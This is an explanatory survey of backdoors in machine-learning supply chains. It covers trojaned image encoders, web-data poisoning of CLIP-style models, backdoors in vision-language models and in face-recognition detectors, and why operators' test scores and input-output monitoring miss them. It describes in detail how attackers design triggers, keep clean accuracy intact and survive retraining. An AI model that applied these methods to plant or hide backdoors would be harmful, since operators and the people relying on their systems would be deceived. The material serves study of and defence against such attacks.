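# Compromised preprocessing components in machine-learning supply chains, and whether monitoring a model's inputs and outputs can detect them

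## How a classifier comes to depend on a component its operator did not build

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or "benign" or "malignant" for a photograph of a skin lesion. A machine-learning classifier's behaviour comes from its weights, which are numbers that a training procedure adjusts to fit examples. Many such classifiers receive data only after other models and programs have cropped, cleaned, resized or summarised it. The operator, meaning the organisation that runs the classifier and relies on its decisions, often got these upstream components from somebody else. An attacker who tampers with an upstream component can change the classifier's decisions without touching the classifier. The operator's most natural defence is input-output monitoring, which means judging whether the system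 is sound from a record of what enters and leaves the classifier. How much the operator can learn from that record depends on how the components are connected.

### From camera to decision

A firm that makes software for reading traffic signs might want to tell forty kinds of sign apart using a few thousand labelled photographs. Its engineers could download an image encoder from a public website and train a small classifier of their own on top of it.

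A camera on the car captures a frame. A library routine, which the firm did not write either, crops the frame around the sign and resizes it to a standard 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers at three colour values per pixel. (A system for text instead uses a tokeniser, which splits the text into short pieces and replaces each piece with a number.) The encoder, also called a feature extractor, turns these numbers into a much shorter list, such as 512 numbers, called the embedding. A good encoder gives similar embeddings to pictures with similar content, so the embeddings of two stop signs photographed in different weather are close together, and that of a speed-limit sign is farther away. The firm's own model, the downstream classifier, uses the embedding to score each of the forty signs, and the sign with the highest score becomes the label. Ordinary software then turns the label into a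 decision to brake, warn the driver or do nothing. Some systems also contain a decoder, which turns a list of numbers back into an image, text or other data.

*Backdoor Attacks against Learning Systems*, a 2017 conference paper by Ji, Zhang and Wang, describes the core of this pipeline as two functions. The encoder *g* maps an input *x* to an embedding *v* = *g*(*x*), and the classifier *f* maps *v* to a label, so the system computes *f*(*g*(*x*)). In general *g* is many-to-one, so different images can share an embedding, and *f* cannot recover information that *g* discards. If the encoder gives a photograph of a stop sign the embedding of a speed-limit sign, even a flawless classifier will output "speed limit".

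A developer can train the encoder and classifier together, which Ji and colleagues call full-system tuning, or hold the encoder fixed and train only the classifier, which they call partial-system tuning. The traffic-sign firm uses partial-system tuning. In its simplest form, the firm's classifier has 512 × 40 weights and 40 offsets, or 20,520 adjustable numbers, while image encoders commonly have tens of millions. The firm therefore sets well under one per cent of the numbers that determine its system's output, and people it does not know set the rest.

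This arrangement is common. For *Software Dependencies 2.0*, Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) read the code of 401 fairly popular GitHub projects that used pretrained models for their main function. The pretrained model mainly extracted features in 59% of the pipelines, made the prediction itself in 21%, and generated new content in 20%. About half of the projects contained more than one model, and in 42% of the interactions between models in those projects, one model passed its output to another as input. The code dates from February 2024, and generation has very likely become more common since, but passing embeddings from one model to another is still the pattern that matters for classifiers.

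### Why operators reuse encoders

Labeled images are scarce, and training an image encoder from scratch takes a great many. ImageNet, the collection behind many image encoders, holds over 14 million pictures that people sorted by hand into more than 20,000 categories (Lohn 2021, *Poison in the Well*). A firm with a few thousand photographs of road signs cannot train a comparable encoder from scratch, and would have to pay for the computing if it could. It can instead reuse an encoder made for general photographs, which needs little or no retraining because edges, shapes and lettering look much the same on road signs as on anything else. Engineers call this transfer learning, and according to Lohn it reduces the time, skill, money and data needed.

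The firm saves money by not training its own encoder, but it also learns less about what the encoder does. It would have learned this by collecting the pictures, choosing the training procedure, and watching what the model got wrong during training.

Once in place, a borrowed model tends to stay. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) followed 323 open-source projects through 4,988 releases. Developers changed their pretrained models in 406 of 2,814 steps from one release to the next, about a third as often as they changed ordinary software libraries, and they mostly added models and left the old ones in. A compromised encoder could therefore stay in a product for years. Bad updates may also have more chances to slip in than this count suggests, because it covers models that developers added, removed or exchanged, but not new files that a publisher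 releases under an old name. Only 12% of the projects that Yasmin and colleagues examined fixed the version of any model they loaded. In the others, an encoder could change without any change to the project's own code.

### Hubs, packages and vendors

Most borrowed encoders come from a model hub, a website where anyone can publish a model for others to download. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the dominant hub, counted more than two million public models and 13 million users in 2025. By August 2026 the hub had 2.96 million model repositories, according to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*.

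Downloads are concentrated in a small share of the available models. The 200 most popular, about one in ten thousand, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads in Hugging Face's figures. theCUBE Research counted some 1.55 billion downloads of one small text encoder, already several years old, in the first seven months of 2026. Automated systems inflate such totals, so they do not measure people or products, but they do show how widely one compromised file could spread. A popular model may also come from outside the large laboratories. Independent or unaffiliated developers' models made up 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022, and many of these developers publish compressed or adapted versions of other people's models. The traffic-sign firm may well have downloaded a smaller copy of a famous encoder, published by someone it did not know.

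The resizing routine came instead from a package repository, the equivalent of a hub for ordinary code. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes attackers using both hubs and package repositories to deliver malicious files. Vendors are the remaining source. A camera maker may build image correction into its device, and a cloud company may sell access to an encoder that it can change without telling its customers.

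Behind each of these sources stand further sources. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, divide the AI supply chain into four layers, which map easily onto the example:

- Data acquisition covers the photographs behind the encoder, along with the software that gathered and filtered them.
- Training covers the making of the encoder and any later adaptation by someone else.
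- Integration and inference (inference means running a finished model on new inputs) covers the resizing code, the conversion of the encoder to a format that suits the car's computer, and the program that connects the encoder to the classifier.
- A shared substrate of operating systems, graphics drivers and prepackaged software environments lies under all the rest.

Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference stack of 48 widely used open-source projects. The projects had 4,664 direct dependencies. Including indirect dependencies, the total was 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code. No sign-reading firm would run all 48 projects, so this total is closer to an upper limit than an average, but even a small fraction of that code is more than a firm could read.

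Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public security database had flagged. They found 3,757 of them, or 22.1%, in the code of 5,040 repositories. A flag can mean that a file can run code when someone loads it, that the model's structure contains a hidden modification, or that the model performs unsafe operations while running. It does not establish that anyone has used the weakness, and the most-referenced model was a test file from Hugging Face itself. A model with hidden behaviour in its weights alone would not necessarily be flagged. More tellingly, they mined 1,156 source files for the recurring ways in which developers load flagged models, and found that none of these patterns included a check of provenance, a verifiable record of where a model came from and how its makers produced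 it.

### Three senses of "hidden"

People speak of a "hidden" component in at least three senses, and the remedies differ so much that it pays to keep them apart.

The operator may not know that the component exists. The traffic-sign firm knows its encoder's name, but may not know that the publisher adapted it from an earlier model, or that the resizing routine calls a second library to open image files. Documentation often omits even the names of the models. In 58.9% of the projects that Yasmin and colleagues studied, the names of the pretrained models appeared only in the source code, and just 21.2% listed all of them anywhere else. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, surveyed 50 people who publish language models and 95 who build software with them. Of the builders, 31.4% had traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent, 45.3%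 named undocumented base models as an obstacle, and only 6.3% put hidden upstream dependencies among their three main worries. About one in twenty of the invited builders replied, and those who did probably care about the subject more than most, so the true rate of tracing may be lower.

An operator may also know about the component but be unable to inspect it. Security researchers distinguish black-box access, where one can only send a model queries and read its answers, from white-box access, where one can also read its weights and structure. Smith and Ingram use these terms for attackers, but the terms apply equally to anyone who wants to check a model. An encoder that a vendor runs as a paid service allows black-box access at best. A downloaded encoder allows white-box access, but this helps only partly, because the file consists of tens of millions of numbers. Cesarano and Monperrus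 distinguish artifacts such as program code, whose behaviour a reader can work out from the contents, from trained artifacts such as model weights, whose behaviour nobody can infer by inspection alone. In a survey by Ajibode and colleagues, 14.7% of model users said they verify a base model by manual audit or by inspecting its weights, while 40% rely on the labels and descriptions on the hub.

An operator may also know the component, and perhaps even hold an identical copy of it, but be unable to see its inputs. Suppose the firm sells its service to a delivery company that refuses to share street photographs because they show faces and number plates. The encoder then runs inside the vans, and the firm receives only embeddings. An engineer who doubts a label has no photograph to check it against. With the photograph, a person could notice that the "speed limit" sign is a stop sign, even without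 knowing anything about the encoder. The firm's only evidence of what was on the road is the embedding, which the encoder itself produced.

### Backdoors, and why a good test score says little about them

Ordinary tests will usually expose a borrowed component that works badly. A backdoor (or trojan) is harder to find because it is behaviour that someone has hidden in a model or program and that appears only on certain inputs. The feature of an input that activates the backdoor is called the trigger.

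As Ji and colleagues define the attack, the attacker picks an input *x*\* and a label *y*\*, then replaces the encoder *g* with a doctored version *ĝ*. The full system must assign *y*\* to *x*\*, and on every other input *f*(*ĝ*(*x*)) must stay about the same as *f*(*g*(*x*)). They tested this on a skin-cancer screening system, using chosen patients' images as triggers. The simulated attacker knew nothing about the classifier but had some of the developer's training data. The attack produced the wrong diagnosis in up to 95% of attempts and changed accuracy on other patients' images by less than 2.5%. A trigger can also be a mark added to different images. Smith and Ingram reproduce a well-known demonstration in which a small mark, which can go on any stop sign, leads a model to label the sign a speed-limit sign.

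Researchers use two measurements to describe a backdoor. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the result the attacker wanted. If the attacker wants stop signs bearing the trigger to be classified as "speed limit", and 950 of 1,000 are, the rate is 95%. Clean accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The two can both be high because they are measured on separate sets of images.

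An operator's acceptance test measures something very close to clean accuracy. Let *p* be the share of inputs that carry the trigger, *C* the clean accuracy and *T* the accuracy on triggered inputs. The accuracy over all inputs is then

(1 − *p*) × *C* + *p* × *T*,

which falls short of *C* by *p* × (*C* − *T*), and so never by more than *p*. If one sign in 100,000 carries the trigger and the system gets every one of those wrong, overall accuracy drops by at most 0.001 of a percentage point. A test set of 10,000 randomly chosen images would contain no triggered image at all about 90% of the time, since (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 is roughly 0.90.

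Even that overstates what the test can detect, because it assumes the trigger turns up by chance. An attacker can choose a trigger that ordinary photographs of signs never contain. In the test set *p* is then zero, and ten million more photographs of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of how the system handles ordinary signs. The firm could replace a sound encoder with a backdoored one, retrain its classifier, and get the same 97% test score as before.

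## Backdoors in pretrained encoders

If the traffic-sign firm downloads a backdoored encoder, the classifier it trains on that encoder will inherit the backdoor, even when the firm's photographs are genuine, its labels are correct, and its engineers do the training on their own machines.

### How an honest classifier inherits a backdoor

An embedding of 512 numbers is a point in a space with 512 dimensions, and training a classifier on embeddings means dividing that space into regions, one for each label. In the simplest case, the classifier has a list of weights *w*ₖ and an offset *b*ₖ for each sign *k*. To score an embedding *v* for that sign, it multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products, and then adds the offset. The score is written *w*ₖ · *v* + *b*ₖ, and the classifier picks the sign with the highest score. The region for "speed limit" is the set of points where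 "speed limit" scores highest. Training shifts the boundaries until the embeddings of most of the photographs fall in the right regions.

A backdoored encoder leaves the embeddings of photographs without the trigger nearly unchanged. The firm's photographs don't contain the trigger, so the classifier's boundaries end up about where they would have been with a clean encoder. But the backdoored encoder gives any photograph with the trigger an embedding close to that of a real speed-limit sign. The classifier labels it "speed limit" because its embedding falls on the same side of the boundary as those of real speed-limit signs.

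The match need not be exact. Take a real speed-limit sign with embedding *r*, which the classifier labels correctly, and let *m*ⱼ be the lead in score that "speed limit" has over some other sign *j* at that point. Moving a distance *d* away from *r* can shrink this lead by at most *d* × ‖*w*ₛ − *w*ⱼ‖, where *w*ₛ holds the weights for "speed limit" and the bars denote the length of the difference between the two lists. A triggered image at distance *d* from *r* therefore gets the label "speed limit" whenever

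*d* < *m*ⱼ / ‖*w*ₛ − *w*ⱼ‖ for every other sign *j*.

The right-hand side is the distance from *r* to the boundary with sign *j*. A good classifier should keep real speed-limit signs far from its boundaries, but this also gives the attacker a larger margin.

More clean photographs would not help much. To exclude the triggered images, the classifier's boundary would have to separate them from the real speed-limit signs nearby, and nothing in clean data would cause training to put it there. The attack can still fail if the firm's task has no "speed limit" label, if the classifier mislabels the sign at *r*, or if the firm retrains the encoder and so moves the triggered embeddings. Much of the research since 2017 has studied how far an attacker can overcome these obstacles.

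### From a Swedish traffic-sign test to latent backdoors

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a backdoored model for US traffic signs that misclassified more than 90% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. They then simulated an unsuspecting user who downloads a backdoored US model and adapts it to Swedish signs. They kept the layers that extract visual features and retrained the last three layers from scratch on clean Swedish photographs.

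The resulting classifier got 74.9% of clean Swedish images right, slightly more than the 72.7% for a classifier built the same way on a US model without a backdoor. On images with the trigger, its accuracy fell to 61.6%. The classifier without the backdoor scored 70.2% on those images, so the trigger itself caused a small part of the drop and the backdoor caused the rest. The 25% drop reported in the paper's abstract comes from a strengthened version of the attack, which lowered accuracy on triggered images to 45.1%. That version also lowered accuracy on clean images to 68.3%, which a careful user might have noticed.

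The attacker could make the Swedish classifier less accurate but could not choose its outputs. Still, Gu and colleagues found that groups of neurons that fired only for the trigger in the US model also fired for it in the Swedish one, so retraining the last layers had not removed the neurons behind the backdoor.

The skin-cancer attack that Ji and colleagues published in the same year did let the attacker choose the label, but the attacker needed some of the developer's training data. *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that does not need this data. The attacker has a genuine encoder to modify, the particular input that will serve as the trigger, and one example of the class it should be mistaken for. The attacker does not know what classifier the developer will add or how the developer will train it.

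They tried this on skin-cancer screening, speech recognition, face verification and a steering system that combines several encoders. On the three systems with a single encoder, the attack succeeded more than 96% of the time with well-chosen settings, while accuracy on the developer's own task changed by less than 0.6 percentage points. In the skin-cancer system, the change was 0.3 points on a test set of roughly 650 images, or about two images. A change that small would not make a developer suspect sabotage, since training the same model twice can easily produce a larger difference.

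Ji and colleagues also tested the attack on the skin-cancer system with three alternative designs for the classifier that the developer adds to the encoder. Success ranged from 80% to 99%, and 73% of the doctored encoders worked with all three designs. The attack still worked when the developer retrained the whole system, including the encoder. Its main limitation is that each trigger is one specific input or a slightly blurred copy of it. An attacker can build in several triggers, but accuracy on other patients then falls further. With ten chosen photographs, the system misclassified all ten in 90% of trials, and the loss of accuracy on other patients rose to 1.2 percentage points. This may be enough for a criminal who wants one face to pass a check, but the method would not produce a mark that works on any stop sign.

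Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, combined a reusable trigger with a chosen label. They called the result a latent backdoor because the attacker targets a label that the published model does not yet have. Someone who tests the model before adapting it therefore cannot find an image that it wrongly assigns to that label. The backdoor becomes active when a later developer adds the label and trains on clean examples of it.

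In their traffic-sign experiment, the published model recognised 43 kinds of German sign, and the later developer adapted it to 17 kinds of US sign. The adapted model gave every image containing the trigger the US label the attacker had chosen. The attacker needed 50 photographs of the target sign to achieve this; with only one, average success fell to 70.1%. Accuracy on clean images was 85.6%, against 84.7% when the starting model had no backdoor. In face recognition, the attack again succeeded 100% of the time, but clean accuracy dropped from 97.4% to 91.8%. A developer who had built a second system from a model without the backdoor would have seen this drop, but few developers do so.

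A latent backdoor works only if the later task includes the target label and the developer leaves the infected layers unchanged. Yao and colleagues found that tutorials from Google and Facebook advised developers to retrain only the last layer, which made the second condition easier to meet. An attacker can also publish such advice with the model. Of the four defences they tried, only retraining more of the layers disrupted the backdoor, and this sometimes reduced accuracy. In the 2018 result, however, retraining every layer made little difference. The attacks, models and training procedures all differed, so neither result gives a general rule about retraining.

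### BadEncoder

By 2021 many of the most useful image encoders came from self-supervised learning, which trains on unlabelled data. One common method trains the encoder to give similar embeddings to two altered copies of the same picture and dissimilar embeddings to different pictures. OpenAI instead trained CLIP's image encoder and text encoder together on 400 million captioned images, so that a picture and its caption get similar embeddings.

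Encoders of this kind are trained without labels, so an attacker has none to corrupt. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) ties the backdoor to an example image instead. The attacker picks a downstream task, such as reading traffic signs, and a target class within it, such as "priority sign", then finds at least one picture of that class on the internet. This picture, called the reference image, is *r* in the inequality above.

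The attacker may be the organisation that trained the encoder, or a third party who takes a clean encoder, modifies it and publishes the result. Both start with a clean encoder and a collection of unlabelled images. Neither can access the later developer's data or interfere with the training of the downstream classifier. Jia and colleagues state that the attack works only on customers who take an encoder from an untrusted source.

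The researchers give the attacker two goals. The effectiveness goal is for a classifier built on the encoder for the chosen task to assign the target class to any input with the trigger. The utility goal is for classifiers built on the encoder, for this task or any other, to be as accurate on clean inputs as they would be with the original encoder. Keeping the embeddings of ordinary images close to the original ones serves the utility goal, and the attack also depends on it. When the researchers left this constraint out, clean accuracy fell from about 76% to 50%, and attack success fell to 9% because the classifier no longer labelled the reference image correctly.

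The main experiments used encoders trained on small public image collections, including CIFAR10, which has 50,000 tiny training pictures of animals and vehicles and no traffic signs. Other experiments used modified versions of two encoders that companies had released, CLIP and one that Google had trained on ImageNet. All figures are percentages.

| Encoder and later task | Triggered images given the target label: honest encoder | Triggered images given the target label: backdoored encoder | Clean accuracy: honest encoder | Clean accuracy: backdoored encoder |
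|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 encoder, traffic signs | 2.8 | 98.6 | 81.8 | 82.3 |
| CIFAR10 encoder, everyday objects | 10.4 | 99.7 | 76.1 | 76.2 |
| CIFAR10 encoder, house numbers | 37.5 | 99.1 | 58.5 | 69.3 |
| Google's encoder, traffic signs | 5.5 | 98.9 | 76.5 | 78.4 |
| CLIP, traffic signs, trained classifier | 5.4 | 99.3 | 82.4 | 82.1 |
| CLIP, traffic signs, no classifier training | 2.0 | 99.8 | 29.8 | 29.8 |

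Accuracy on clean inputs mostly stayed within one percentage point of the unmodified encoder's. The large exception was images of house numbers, where accuracy rose by more than ten points. The researchers suspect that the extra training improved the encoder's features for these messy images. An operator who compared the two encoders by their test scores on this task would have picked the backdoored one.

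The last row of the table concerns zero-shot classification, in which the operator trains nothing. The operator writes a phrase for each label, such as "a traffic sign photo of a stop sign", and the system chooses the label whose text embedding is most similar to the image's embedding. The attack also worked on traffic signs, but the classifier got only 30% of ordinary signs right, which is too inaccurate for anyone to install. The zero-shot result on everyday objects is more worrying, because the backdoored system was 92.8% accurate, compared with 94.6% for the clean one, and gave nearly every triggered image the target label.

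One encoder could also carry several backdoors. An attack that targeted traffic signs, house numbers and everyday objects together succeeded 93% of the time on traffic signs and 100% on the other two. The attacker didn't need images similar to the encoder's training data. When the attacker's unlabelled images were photographs of food, success rates on the three tasks ranged from 85% to 98%.

The attack's success depended far more on the reference image. Jia and colleagues tried three photographs of trucks, and the success rate was 99.7% with the first, 11.6% with the second and 0.2% with the third. The attacker had moved the triggered images close to the reference image each time, but the classifier recognised only the first photograph as a truck. An attacker cannot check this in advance without the developer's classifier, but can reduce the risk by using several photographs at once. Using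 all three gave a success rate of 99.2%.

According to *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and similar systems, a single compromised encoder passes its backdoor to all downstream tasks. This claim goes further than the BadEncoder experiments, which show the attacker's chosen outcome in tasks the attacker had selected beforehand. In a task without the target class, a triggered image would still get an odd embedding, but the attacker would not have chosen the label the classifier gives it. The three defences that Jia and colleagues tested did not solve the problem for the tasks the attacker had selected.

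### Poisoned training data

The attacker in BadEncoder has to get a doctored file to the victim, so an operator who downloads only from the original publisher and checks that the file is genuine avoids that attack. But a publisher can also release a backdoored encoder without knowing it. CLIP and similar models learn from images and captions that programs collect from the web, mostly without human review, so anyone who posts a picture online could get it into the training data.

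Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, measured how many poisoned examples an attacker would need. They trained CLIP-style models on Conceptual Captions, a collection of 3 million captioned web images, after adding images that contained a trigger and had misleading captions. With 300 such images, or 0.01% of the collection, about half of their attempts to backdoor a zero-shot classifier succeeded. Earlier attacks on ordinary classifiers, which left the labels looking correct, had needed about 1% of the training data. Attacks meant to make a model misclassify one particular image needed even fewer examples, succeeding 40% of the time with three. None of the poisoned models was significantly less accurate than a clean one.

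They also measured how the poison affected the similarity between embeddings, on a scale where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. Two unrelated natural images typically score about 0.1, but two images with the trigger scored 0.78, whatever else they showed. Poisoning therefore gathered the triggered images into one part of the embedding space, much as BadEncoder does by modifying the encoder directly.

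Carlini and Terzis found that a backdoor could work against zero-shot classification yet fail against a classifier trained on the same encoder's embeddings, which is somewhat reassuring for operators who train their own classifiers. They left the reason open. One possibility is that the poison pulls triggered images towards the embeddings of certain captions, whereas a trained classifier learns its class regions from image embeddings. However, both kinds of classifier were vulnerable to attacks on a single chosen image.

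Later attacks have improved on the 50% success rate, and Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) report in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* that current methods succeed close to 100% of the time with the same 0.01% of the data poisoned. They also found that standard statistical methods can pick out the poisoned images quite easily, because unusually few other embeddings lie near theirs. Whoever trains the encoder can use these methods to search the training data, but the traffic-sign firm cannot because it does not have that data.

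While testing their method, Huang and colleagues found a backdoor that apparently nobody had planted. It was already in the original Conceptual Captions dataset and had passed into a popular model from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. Web images contain many accidental regularities, and a large model can turn one of them into a trigger. An encoder from an honest publisher can therefore contain a backdoor, and finding one does not prove that there was an attack.

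Text encoders are open to the same kind of attack. Carlini and Terzis concentrated on images but confirmed that they could poison the text half of the model as well. In many image generators, a text encoder turns the user's request into embeddings, and a separate model produces a picture from them. If a certain word in a request caused the encoder to output the embedding of a different request, the second model would produce the wrong picture even though nobody had tampered with it. The user would see the picture and could notice the error, a check that most operators of a classifier don't have.

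### Encoders inside vision-language models

Since about 2023, the most prominent use of image encoders has been in vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. An image encoder processes the picture, a small model called a connector converts the result into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. Developers commonly keep the encoder fixed, or "frozen". *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) describes this as the typical way to use CLIP, in image search and safety-critical applications as well as in vision-language models. Freezing saves money and preserves the encoder's quality, but it also preserves any backdoor in the encoder.

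Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, tested whether a compromised encoder alone could mislead a vision-language model that uses it. They modified only the encoders of two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. The attack was meant to make each model describe any image containing the trigger as if it were a target picture chosen by the attacker, such as a cat lying on a carpet. They counted a trial as a success if the caption included the main subject of the target picture. Across 10,000 images from five collections, the success rate was 100% for LLaVA and 98% to 99% for MiniGPT-4.

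LLaVA's scores on eight standard tests fell by an average of 1.4 points without the trigger and were on average 77.6% below normal with it. On two question-answering tests, LLaVA still got nearly 35% right with the trigger, but over a third of those questions had only two possible answers, and it did little better than chance on them. It got about 15% of the open questions right.

Every targeted attack on classifiers had required the target class to be among the operator's labels. These results removed that requirement, because a language model has no fixed set of labels and can describe whatever the embedding represents. Liu and Zhang therefore assume an attacker who knows nothing about the later system or its purpose. The false description also stays consistent across follow-up questions, since the language model answers them all from the same false embedding. The encoder modified for the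 version of LLaVA with 7 billion weights worked equally well, without further effort, in the version with 13 billion.

Older encoder attacks do not always work on language models that accept images. When Liu and Zhang adapted BadEncoder to these models, it succeeded 99% of the time with MiniGPT-4's encoder but only about 2% with the CLIP encoder in LLaVA, where it also ruined performance on ordinary images. A typical classifier uses a summary of a few hundred numbers per image, while these language models receive more than 40,000, so an attacker must control far more detail to produce a convincing false scene. The newer attack still needs a clean copy of the encoder, some unrelated images (5,000 in the experiments) and a developer who adopts the modified version.

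Recent work has found other places to put a backdoor in these systems. *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) demonstrates one in the connector, which is tiny compared with the models it joins and has received much less scrutiny. In *Under the Skin*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) show that an image passing through an uncompromised encoder can trigger a backdoor in the language model behind it. An operator who traces a wrong answer to a particular image therefore cannot conclude that the image encoder is at fault.

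Retraining a downloaded model protects developers less than the 2019 experiments suggested. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) tests an attack on models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. The attacker modified the base model before release, and the user then retrained it on clean data. The backdoor still worked in 95.3% of trials on a standard set of simulated tasks, compared with 31.7% for an earlier attack, and in 79.8% of trials with real robots. Performance on ordinary tasks hardly changed, at 95.0% compared with 96.4% for a normal model. In *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), the encoder's backdoor stays dormant until retraining the encoder for a new task activates it, although the attacker has to guess roughly what that task and its target class will be.

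## Compromised detectors and filters in multi-stage systems

A backdoored encoder can mislead the classifier directly behind it because that classifier receives only the embedding. Many systems have more stages, and the uncompromised ones might stop what a compromised one lets through. For example, if a face detector crops a face badly, a later model may reject the crop. Face recognition is a good way to test this possibility because these systems commonly use three separately trained models between the camera and the decision, and each may come from a different supplier.

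### A face-recognition system with one bad model

Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, built complete face-recognition systems and put a backdoor in one model at a time. A photograph goes through five stages:

1. The detector finds each face and outputs a box around it, along with the positions of landmarks such as the eyes.
2. Alignment, an ordinary program with no training, turns and scales the cropped face so that the eyes land in fixed positions.
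3. The liveness check (or antispoofer) estimates whether the crop shows a live person or a spoof, such as a printed photograph or a video on a screen.
4. The extractor, which is the encoder of this system, turns the aligned face into an embedding of 512 numbers.
5. The matcher compares this embedding *e*₁ with an embedding *e*₂ stored when somebody enrolled. It declares a match if (*e*₁ · *e*₂) / (‖*e*₁‖ ‖*e*₂‖), which measures how closely the two point in the same direction, reaches a set threshold.

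The main attack needs an accomplice to enrol while wearing the trigger. Anyone who later wears the same trigger should match the accomplice's record and get the accomplice's access. A variant without an accomplice, which tries to make a triggered face match many ordinary people, succeeded at most 15.2% of the time, even in tests of the extractor alone.

Le Roux and colleagues ran 15 attack scenarios on 20 configurations, which combined two detectors, two liveness checks and five extractors. Their benchmark had 4,096 images of 256 people, with half the images showing live faces and half showing spoofs. They used the spoofs when the liveness check was the compromised model and the live faces otherwise. Each half contains 2,088,960 pairs of images that show different people, any of which could produce a false match.

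When tested separately, the compromised models appeared to work normally. The clean version of the smaller detector scored 97.8% on average precision, a standard measure that accounts for both missed faces and false alarms, and the backdoored versions scored between 97.9% and 98.7%. Attack success rates in these tests reached 99.6% for detectors and 100% for liveness checks and extractors.

### How much of the attack survives

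To measure an attack on the whole system, Le Roux and colleagues defined a survival rate:

survival rate = *P* × *L* × *M*.

*P* is the detector's average precision on triggered faces. *L* is the liveness check's false-acceptance rate, computed over the triggered faces that the detector found. *M* is the extractor's false-acceptance rate, the share of pairs showing different people that the system matches, computed over the images that passed both earlier stages. The result approximates the attacker's chance of getting through, because average precision is not simply the share of faces found. The formula also counts the early stages only once, although the accomplice's enrolment picture has to pass them too, which an accomplice who can try again will probably manage.

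In one scenario, the compromised detector reports the landmarks of triggered faces in the wrong places, and the liveness check and extractor are sound. The detector's average precision on these faces was 97.4%, the liveness check accepted 97.6% of them, and the extractor and matcher took 98.3% of the remaining pairs for the same person:

0.974 × 0.976 × 0.983 ≈ 0.934, or 93.4%.

The table gives this result and others from the same configuration, as percentages. A patch trigger covers a small area, while a diffuse trigger is a pattern spread over the whole face. Where the researchers tried a trigger at two strengths, the table shows the result for the more successful strength.

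| Compromised model | Trigger | *P* | *L* | *M* | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, misplaces landmarks | diffuse | 97.4 | 97.6 | 98.3 | 93.4 |
| Detector, misplaces landmarks | patch | 99.5 | 35.5 | 83.3 | 29.4 |
| Detector, reports a face that is not there | diffuse | 99.9 | 72.7 | 98.8 | 71.8 |
| Detector, reports a face that is not there | patch | 99.9 | 58.3 | 99.7 | 58.1 |
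| Liveness check | diffuse | 94.2 | 97.7 | 89.6 | 82.5 |
| Liveness check | patch | 99.3 | 43.3 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Extractor | diffuse | 94.2 | 79.4 | 95.3 | 71.3 |
| Extractor | patch | 99.0 | 20.5 | 97.8 | 19.8 |

When a compromised detector misplaces the landmarks, the alignment program works as intended but produces a badly tilted face. Le Roux and colleagues suggest that the later models did not learn to handle such faces. The extractor then gives different people similar embeddings. The patch results support this explanation. An uncompromised extractor confused 2.9% of pairs when the faces wore a patch but were properly aligned, and 83.3% when the detector had misplaced the landmarks.

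The 93.4% survival rate depends heavily on the liveness check. This attack's survival rate ranged from 82% to 94% in the ten configurations that used the same liveness model. In the ten that used the other model, it ranged from 0.7% to 1.6%, because that model rejected nearly all the tilted faces. Both liveness models were sound, and an operator choosing between them would have had no reason to consider misplaced landmarks.

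The attack that invents a face was more consistent, with the diffuse version surviving at rates between 68% and 84% in all 20 configurations. The high match rate is not very surprising, because the "face" in both pictures is the same pattern. It is more surprising that an uncompromised liveness check accepted the pattern so often.

**Liveness check.** A backdoor in the liveness check makes the system accept a spoof as a live person, but a false match still requires the extractor to confuse two people. With the patch, 43.3% of the spoofs passed as live, but almost none led to a false match. The survival rate probably understates the danger, because a thief who holds up a printed photograph of the victim relies on the extractor working correctly and needs only to get past the liveness check.

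An attacker who compromises the extractor must first get faces carrying the trigger past two uncompromised models. Only about 20% of the images with a patch trigger reached the extractor, which matched nearly all of them. The same kind of attack succeeded 100% of the time when the extractor was tested alone.

### Accidental filters

The uncompromised liveness check stopped most of those patches by mistake. It should have accepted the faces, which were live, but the patch apparently made them look like spoofs. The published results list a false-rejection rate of 96% for ordinary live faces in this configuration. That column probably records acceptances, because a system that rejected 96% of its users would be useless and the same model had an error rate of only 2.8% when tested alone. If so, the check accepted 96% of ordinary live faces and 20.5% of the same faces with a patch, which is a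 large difference for a model not designed to look for triggers.

One trigger fooled the compromised liveness check 100% of the time when the check was tested alone, but only 7% of spoofs carrying it got through the full system. Le Roux and colleagues think the alignment step damaged the trigger's pattern, which worked only in a precise form.

The diffuse triggers got through much more often, but the backdoor does not account for all of this. The published results include no run in which people wear the diffuse trigger and all three models are sound, but the figures for the separate stages allow an estimate. A sound extractor matched 89.6% of pairs of different people when both wore the pattern, and multiplying this by the rates for a sound detector and liveness check gives about 67%. The rate with the backdoored extractor was only slightly higher, at 71.3%. The backdoor made more difference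 with another extractor, raising false matches from 21% to 48%. With that extractor, faces that a compromised detector had misaligned matched 97% of the time, so the detector attack does not depend on an extractor that already confuses people wearing diffuse patterns.

A system may also be vulnerable without any backdoor. Le Roux and colleagues tested a specially computed mask on three clean models, and it survived 23.6% of the time, slightly more often than the patch did with a backdoored extractor.

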